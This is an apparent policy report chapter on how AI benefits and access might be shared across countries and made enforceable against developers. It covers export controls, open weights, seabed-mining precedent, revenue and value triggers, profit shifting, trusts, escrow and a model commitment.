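OpenAI has also cut its prices in India. In January 2025, ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. That August, OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and in November it began offering new users a free year. India was already OpenAI's second-largest market, according to Wiaterek and Snoeij, so the company had a commercial reason to make these offers. The free year reached ordinary users quickly, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to give them anything afterward.

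Commercial motives make these offers more credible in one respect, because a seller has reason to keep serving customers who pay. They also mean that countries with little money or strategic importance get few offers.

The United Nations is meant to represent those countries too, but it has few AI resources to share. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body distributes chips, models or money. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build countries' AI skills, data and computing capacity. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions and amount to less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries.

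### How countries lose access

Governments can cut off access to a model very quickly. An article in Lawfare reports that the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. Someone paying $20 a month would lose about $12 of service in that time, but a hospital that had reorganised its work around the model could lose far more than a refund would cover. Clare and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before.

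The article argues that American export policy swings between strict and lax because tight controls take billions of dollars in sales from companies the country relies on. If so, foreign customers should expect more interruptions, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Developers also withhold models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Another Lawfare article accepts that export controls on models of this class could be justified, because a hostile user could do serious damage to financial systems and infrastructure if the safeguards failed. A promise of access therefore needs to specify which model it covers, because "frontier AI" could mean the developer's best model or the best one it sells to the public.

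Chips are harder to take back, but the US government still has some control over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. American companies don't need the licence if they meet reporting requirements, so a Brazilian university may need US permission to get chips that an American company can install in Brazil without it.

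The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future exports. These restrictions wouldn't stop the chips they already have from running, but those chips would become outdated within a few years.

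Courts in the recipient's country can sometimes help. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from email and other services after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. But an Indian court would find it much harder to make an American company disobey an order from the US government.

Control over access can also become a bargaining tool. Clare and colleagues worry that a leading state could restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an article recommending that the United States use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals may benefit both sides, but the buyer makes concessions partly to remove an obstacle that the seller created.

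### Can anyone take back downloadable weights?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy, modify and run the model without the developer's servers or permission, and the developer can't recall it. Some other benefits can't be taken back either, including money already spent and know-how already taught, such as how to make a vaccine. But publishing the weights is the only common way to give people a working AI model permanently.

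A country that receives a model still needs computers that can run it. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, about 30 times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A country without suitable chips would have to rent them, and the company renting them out could cut off its access.

Licences can also limit who may use the weights. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union. A bank or government ministry would probably comply with such a term, though an individual might ignore it.

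The developer can also stop publishing new versions, since no company has bound itself to release the next one. Recent Chinese models, many of them downloadable, trail the best American ones by only a few months, according to Lawfare. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, everyone would still have the last published versions, but those would soon fall behind.

For now, downloadable models may be spreading access more effectively than any international agreement. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese downloadable models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because most people use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

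Sharing a model's weights is a credible way to share its benefits because nobody can take the weights back, but that also makes it dangerous. If researchers discover a year after release that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it will be too late to withdraw it. A developer could reduce this risk by promising to publish each model after a fixed delay unless an independent body found it too dangerous. Recipients would get older models but could keep them.

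### Compulsory technology transfer under the law of the sea

Governments once agreed to make companies hand over technology. In 1982 they adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an international mining company, the Enterprise, that would mine on behalf of all countries.

A private company that wanted a mining contract had to promise to sell the Enterprise the technology it used, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that planned to mine could benefit from the same promise. The promise would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, and arbitrators could settle disputes over the terms.

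The treaty's technology-transfer requirement was much more specific than any current promise to share AI. It had a trigger, a rule for setting the price and an authority that could refuse a contract to a company that didn't agree. But the authority had power only over companies whose governments joined the treaty. The United States refused to sign, partly because it objected to compulsory technology transfer, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the treaty to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. Few of them had mining technology to share or money to fund the Enterprise.

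In July 1994, before the treaty took effect, governments adopted an agreement that cancelled the duty to transfer technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. If they couldn't, the authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate. Nobody had started commercial mining, so no company ever had to transfer anything under the original rule. Britain, Germany and Japan later joined the treaty, but the United States still hasn't.

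Another part of the bargain survived. A company applying to explore the seabed normally has to identify an area big enough for two mines, and the authority reserves half of it for developing countries or the Enterprise. The company must also train people from developing countries. It takes on these duties when it applies, while it still needs the authority's approval. But reserved areas don't always benefit poorer countries as much as intended. For example, a Canadian company's subsidiary, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, obtained the right to explore one.

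A treaty that forced AI developers to hand over their best models would probably fail as the 1982 rule did, because it would need the United States and China to join. Reserving computing capacity is more realistic. A country could let a developer build a 100-megawatt data centre on condition that local universities and companies received 5% of its computing power. That 5-megawatt share would run about 3,300 of the chips in the example. The host country would have to secure the share before construction, and this approach would not help countries where no developer wants to build.

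### Sharing power as well as benefits

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit sharing under American or Chinese control is likely to reinforce the two countries' power. They want poorer countries to gain control over AI as well as access to it, and suggest that India could use its large market to demand better terms. Clare and colleagues propose "sharing governance", meaning a real part in decisions about AI. They cite a UN study of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Every member of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

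A country could in principle benefit from AI without having any say in how other countries govern the technology, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefits and the claim to a say as separate. But the two are hard to separate in practice when the benefit is access, because the recipient can't count on keeping it if another government can change the terms whenever it likes.

The main objection to sharing access is the security risk. If more countries can build the most capable models, criminals and hostile governments have more chances to misuse or steal them. More competition could also lead developers to skip safety tests. Clare and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing, and that poorer countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond.

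This is a strong objection to spreading the ability to build dangerous models, but a much weaker one to giving recipients a say over their own access, which would not give anyone a new weapon. For example, an agreement could require six months' notice before a supplier ended access for commercial or political reasons. It could allow immediate suspension in an emergency, but require the supplier to justify it to a joint panel within two weeks and keep an older, safer model running in the meantime. Leading states would still dislike having foreigners review their security decisions, so they might accept the notice period but not the panel.

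Poorer countries have made a similar trade before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many other states resent it. A country that agreed not to build frontier AI in return for access would be wise to get chips and training before giving up its programme, and to keep the right to restart the programme if access stopped.

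## Checking and enforcing an AI developer's promise

A country that keeps its own AI programme in reserve can restart it if a supplier cuts off access. Most people who might be promised a share of an AI developer's gains have no such fallback, so they depend on the terms of the promise, starting with the event that makes a payment due.

### Four triggers for one fast-growing firm

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue in its first year, and its revenue doubles every year. It spends everything it earns on staff, research and rented computing power, so it makes no profit. Investors value it at ten times its revenue. It halves its prices every year, so the number of requests its models answer quadruples. In the first year, it promises to start sharing its gains once it passes a threshold. The table compares four thresholds it might choose.

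| Year | Profit | Revenue | Company value | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 0 | $20 billion | $200 billion | 4 trillion |
| 3 | 0 | $40 billion | $400 billion | 16 trillion |
| 4 | 0 | $80 billion | $800 billion | 64 trillion |
| 5 | 0 | $160 billion | $1.6 trillion | 256 trillion |
| 6 | 0 | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion | 1,024 trillion |
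| Threshold | $10 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion | 10 trillion |
| First passed | Not by year 6 | Year 5 | Year 4 | Year 3 |

The order depends on where the drafters set the thresholds, but no profit threshold would have worked. The developer can avoid one without cheating if it keeps investing, and by year 6 it is worth $3.2 trillion and owes nothing. If growth stopped in year 7 and the firm kept 30% of its $640 billion in revenue, its profit would jump to $192 billion, and the promise would fall due when the firm was best able to refuse.

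Renting computing power also helps keep profit down, because rent counts as a cost straight away. If the firm bought $30 billion of chips that lasted five years, its accounts would normally show a cost of $6 billion a year, so it might report a profit even with no cash left.

Revenue is harder to hide, but the contract has to define it. Suppose the firm sells through cloud companies that keep 30% of what customers pay. It could report revenue of $112 billion in year 5 instead of $160 billion. If it owed 1% of revenue above $100 billion, its payment would fall from $600 million to $120 million. The contract should therefore count everything customers pay, as well as investment gains in case the firm uses its AI to trade shares. But a revenue charge is harder on firms with thin margins. A 1% charge takes half the profit of a firm that earns 2% on its sales, but only a fortieth of the profit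 of one that earns 40%.

A trigger based on company value can take effect before the firm has spare cash, so it works best if the firm pays in shares. If the company's value later collapses, the shares lose value too, and the firm isn't left with a debt it can't pay. A private firm could delay the trigger by putting off its next funding round, and any firm could lower its value by spinning off a division. Drafters can deal with spin-offs by counting the value of both companies.

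The volume of requests is the easiest measure to manipulate, because the developer decides what counts as a request. Volume also keeps rising even when prices fall so far that the firm gains nothing. It suits promises of access better than promises of money, but a share of computing capacity would be harder to manipulate for promises of access too.

O'Keefe and colleagues (2019) wanted a formula that made it easy to tell whether a firm had met its obligations and always gave the firm a reason to earn more. They chose to base it on profit, which does poorly on the first criterion. A trigger based on the firm's value, operating in steps, nearly meets both. If the firm gives away 2% of its shares on reaching $500 billion, its owners are worse off just above that threshold, but they recover the loss once the firm's value grows by about another 2%. The best combination is probably a value trigger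 for payments in shares and a revenue trigger for payments in cash.

### How easily profit moves

A multinational also has some choice over which of its companies reports a profit. An AI developer could sell the rights to a new model to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country for $1 billion, before anyone knew what the model was worth. It could then pay the subsidiary $20 billion a year to use it. If the developer had promised to share only the parent company's own profit, the profit covered by the promise would fall by $20 billion a year, even though the group as a whole earned as much as before.

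Such transfers are common. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that in 2023 multinationals shifted to tax havens 34% of the profits they reported outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975. The profits shifted in 2023 were about 7% of all corporate profits. The estimate is based on comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents, and the method counts the excess as shifted profit. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, used the same method to estimate that 36% was shifted in 2015, and found that American multinationals shifted twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

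The true figure may be lower. Studies of individual firms find that reported profits fall by only a little over 1% for each percentage point added to the tax rate, according to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*. A promise of 10% of a subsidiary's profit works much like a 10-point tax, so on that estimate the subsidiary would report roughly 10% less profit. Profit shifting has also declined slightly since 2015. But in 2026 governments agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the 15% global minimum tax, and most leading AI developers are American.

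Windfall profits seem to move to tax havens more easily than ordinary profits. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (2026) tracks oil and mining groups as commodity prices change, and finds that 20 cents of each extra dollar of windfall profit went to subsidiaries in tax havens. The average for all their profits is about 12 cents per dollar, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026). The share could well be higher for AI, because a developer can assign the rights to a model to a subsidiary almost anywhere, while a mine can't be moved.

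The remedy is to count the profit of the whole group, as the Windfall Clause does, so that payments between its companies cancel out. Slides on the mining research from the Addis Tax Initiative, a partnership that helps developing countries raise revenue, recommend this for windfall taxes and suggest taxing gains in market value as an alternative. However, group accounts don't solve the problem of reinvestment, and they leave out companies the founders own separately.

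### Who can check?

A developer's auditors already examine its revenue and profit every year. But the company pays them, and their job is to check that its accounts follow accounting rules, not that it has kept a promise to outsiders. The beneficiaries would need their own accountant, with a contractual right to inspect the company's financial records.

A listed company has to publish much of the necessary information, and anyone can look up its share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, but companies that publish false figures risk lawsuits from the commission and from investors. Securities filings are therefore good evidence of revenue and value, but they rarely show what one subsidiary charges another.

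Charity regulators can demand information from a foundation that holds a developer's shares. They generally have no such power over the developer itself, although California obtained some by agreement with OpenAI.

Outside evaluators have recently gained much deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a condition that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model design. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

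METR assesses safety and doesn't check payments, but the arrangement is a useful model for anyone who does. Its first results also show a limitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its account of the missing evidence.

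The contract could set tighter limits on what the company keeps secret from a payments inspector, because knowing the amount owed wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. The inspector would need to see sales ledgers, the share register and contracts between affiliates, but not the models. The company could be allowed to withhold customers' names, but not the total due or how it is calculated.

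### Who can enforce?

The simplest way to make the promise enforceable is to name some beneficiaries in the contract. Since 1999 English law has let people who didn't sign a contract enforce it if the contract says they can and identifies them by name or as a class. Naming ten charities on different continents, each with the right to enforce the promise, would avoid the arguments about who qualifies that a promise to "humanity" would invite. The developer would also have to win over all ten to avoid a lawsuit.

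A developer could also promise the money to trustees, who hold property for a stated purpose and can sue a company that fails to hand over what it owes. But somebody also has to be able to sue the trustees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, has a purpose but no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither has much reason to sue if the public receives too little. Delaware law lets the drafters of such a trust choose who can enforce it, so a trust set up to receive payments could name charities instead.

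If the trust is charitable, the state attorney general can also intervene, which is a valuable backstop, but attorneys general have limited staff and answer to local voters. The law on public benefit corporations adds little. According to an article on LexBlog, there is no benchmark for judging how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and a company can shield its directors from liability for such decisions.

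A licensing authority is in a stronger position because it doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered a loss. If a government required a licence to build large data centres or sell advanced models, it could make payment a condition. The authority could then refuse to renew the licence of a firm that hadn't paid, and the firm, rather than the beneficiaries, would have to go to court.

### Getting paid without suing

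A lawsuit over an unpaid windfall could take years, and the remedies may be weak even if the beneficiaries win. Three arrangements can give the beneficiaries something of value, or withhold something from the developer, before a dispute starts.

| Arrangement | What happens if the firm refuses to pay? | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable trust holding shares | The trust still owns the shares | The firm may pay no dividends or dilute the stake | Gains of unknown size |
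| Escrow | An agent releases what it already holds | Ties up assets in advance | Known amounts due soon |
| Conditional licence | The firm can't renew or expand | The authority may not dare to use its power | Yearly payments |

"Irrevocable" means that the company can't take the shares back. The trustees also need to be independent, since a company that can replace them at will can usually get what it wants. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that self-appointed guardians can harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They are concerned with guardians who can override investors on how to run the business. A trust that only collects money has much less reason to fight the other shareholders, because it gains when the company does. Fried and Reiter make a similar point about the trust that controls Hershey and the foundation that controls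 Novo Nordisk, whose aims align closely with investors' interests. The same alignment makes a trust that only collects money a poor guardian of safety.

In escrow, a neutral agent holds assets and releases them when a stated event occurs. A developer can deposit shares or next year's payment, though not a windfall that doesn't exist yet. The agent should release the assets when the inspector certifies that the event has occurred. Ordinary escrow agents often wait for both sides to agree or for a court to decide, which would let the developer stall. A developer that has promised access to a model could even deposit the model's weights, to be released if it cuts off service, much as software companies deposit source code for customers, but the deposited weights would attract thieves.

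Conditional licences resemble the levy on South African hoodia growers, who had to pay before they could export. A government is unlikely to shut down an AI service that the country's hospitals and banks use every day, so threatening to do so isn't very credible. Refusing permission for the next data centre is much easier, because nobody depends on it yet.

A private version would give the trust ownership of the developer's patents and copyrights, and let the developer use them only while it kept paying. The effect would be limited, because models become outdated within months and it isn't clear that copyright protects their weights.

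### A model commitment

The following terms combine a trust, an escrow account and both of the better triggers. They are much shorter than a real contract would be.

1. People around the world should share in the gains from this company's AI, whoever comes to own or sell it.
2. The company gives 5% of its ordinary shares to an independent trust today and can never take them back. It places another 6% with an escrow agent.
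3. Each time the company's share price doubles, the agent passes 1% of the company to the trust, up to a total of 5%. The price is a six-month average, adjusted for share splits and spin-offs.
4. Each year the company pays the trust 1% of the group's worldwide revenue above $100 billion, counting everything customers pay.
5. An inspector chosen by the trust may see any record that affects these amounts, and may publish the amount due without the company's permission.
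6. If the inspector certifies that a payment is 60 days late, the agent gives the trust shares worth the missing amount plus interest, from the remaining 1%.
7. The company gives the trust 90 days' notice before it sells, spins off or exclusively licenses its main AI technology. The new owner must sign this agreement first.
8. The trust and ten named charities may each enforce these terms. Nobody may reduce what the trust is owed unless the trust agrees and a court approves. A court may replace trustees who neglect their duties, but the shares stay in the trust.

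For the firm in the first table, the agreement would cost shareholders $5 billion in year 1, plus the risk of losing the shares in escrow. If the company issued no other shares and its share price rose in line with its value, the trust would own a 10% stake worth $320 billion by year 6. It would also have received $2.8 billion in cash. Anthropic has already set aside a similar first stake, but in a company that it owns.

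Clause 6 requires the firm to pay only the missing amount plus interest, because courts may strike out a larger sum as a penalty. That should be enough to deter non-payment, because the agent already holds the shares and the inspector can see the revenue, so the firm is unlikely to get away with not paying.

### Moving the technology

If the company moves its models to an Irish subsidiary, the trust loses nothing, because the group's revenue and the value of its shares stay the same.

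Selling them cheaply to a company that the founders own is more dangerous. Clause 7 requires the buyer to sign, and the 90 days' notice gives the trust time to ask a court to stop the sale. An earlier version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* would have given its trust only five days to react before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* also raises the possibility that a developer transfers an early system before anyone realises how valuable it will become. Even a strict duty of good faith wouldn't help, because the developer would have done nothing dishonest. The contract could reduce this risk by covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

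No contract of this kind can stop staff from leaving. After the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, several OpenAI researchers left to start their own companies. Gioino reports that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave their new companies a body of guardians like OpenAI's. If a developer's best researchers founded a rival, the trust's stake in the old company would give it no claim on the new one. Only a law that applied to every developer would solve this problem.

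### Selling the business

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever objected, and in 2022 it gave the distributor the rights it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter note that renewal of the licence had required Ben & Jerry's consent. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper covers.)

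Unilever had kept control of the brand's operations and finances, so it could act first and leave the board to sue. Clause 7 tries to prevent this by covering licences and spin-offs as well as sales, and by requiring advance notice. Because the trust owns shares, it would also receive its part of the sale price.

The yearly payments are less secure. A buyer who must take on these payments will offer less for the business, so the owners will look for a buyer who can avoid them. In bankruptcy, American courts can often let a company's assets be sold free of earlier claims, and the trust's shares might then be worth nothing. The trust could protect the yearly payments by taking security over the technology, as a bank does with a mortgage, but lenders would charge the company more if the trust had to be paid before them.

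### Amending the charter

If the promise appeared only in the company's charter, the directors and shareholders could often remove it. At Anthropic, for example, the co-founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they could probably pass most ordinary amendments that the board proposed. The model commitment is a contract and a gift to a trust, so changing the charter doesn't cancel it.

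An amendment could still reduce what the trust's shares pay, because companies can create shares with different rights. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. If a developer pays $60 billion in dividends and the trust owns 10%, the trust should receive $6 billion. But if the developer first creates a new class of shares entitled to the first $50 billion, the trust gets 10% of the remaining $10 billion, or $1 billion. Clause 8 forbids this only if a court reads "what the trust is owed" to include future dividends. A full contract should state that the trust can veto any new shares that rank ahead of its own, and that it may buy its part of any new issue at the same price as other investors.

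Protection in one document also does little good if another document can undo it. Morley and colleagues report that in the original design of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the shareholders' power to override the trustees covered the charter, the trust agreement and the contracts between the two. Fried and Reiter defend this "kill switch" as a restraint on guardians. But if shareholders could dissolve a trust that received payments, they could cancel a debt they owed. Clause 8 therefore lets a court remove bad trustees and leaves the shares where they are.

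### What if the firm is stronger than its government?

All these protections rely on courts, directly or indirectly. A share register matters only because judges recognise it, and an escrow agent is subject to the courts of the country where it operates. A firm with far better AI than any government might ignore a judgment against it in a case, or prevent anyone from bringing one.

History gives the objection some support. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain, France and the United States became much less willing to use military force to protect their companies' contracts abroad. Around the same time, governments seized foreign businesses on an unprecedented scale. In these cases, states broke promises to companies, but the history suggests that a contract may offer little protection when nobody powerful is willing to enforce it.

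For now, governments can put great pressure on developers. The LexBlog article treats the US Defense Department's confrontation with Anthropic in February 2026 as a test of whether a company's governance can withstand the state, and concludes that governments can apply more pressure than any private company can resist. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies, more than states, increasingly control the most advanced models and computing power, and that international bodies lack the means to enforce rules on either. A government strong enough to control a developer may also prefer to keep the windfall at home, and it could forbid payments to foreigners.

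Ordinary shares offer some protection against a firm that is no longer deterred by the courts. If the trust owns the same kind of shares as the founders, staff and pension funds, the firm can't disregard the trust's holding without casting doubt on theirs. A special class of shares would be easier to single out. However, an English court is more likely to order a firm to hand over shares if they are unusual. The trust in the model commitment has less need of such an order because it receives its first shares at the start, so it is better off with ordinary ones.

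The trust can also sell some shares while the courts still work. Suppose it starts with 5% of the firm in the table and sells a tenth of its remaining shares each time the firm doubles in value. By year 6 it will have raised about $22 billion and still own shares worth $94 billion. If it had sold nothing, its shares would be worth $160 billion, so selling early costs it about $43 billion if the firm keeps its word. If the firm repudiates the shares in year 7, the trust still has the $22 billion, provided it has kept the money out of the firm's reach.
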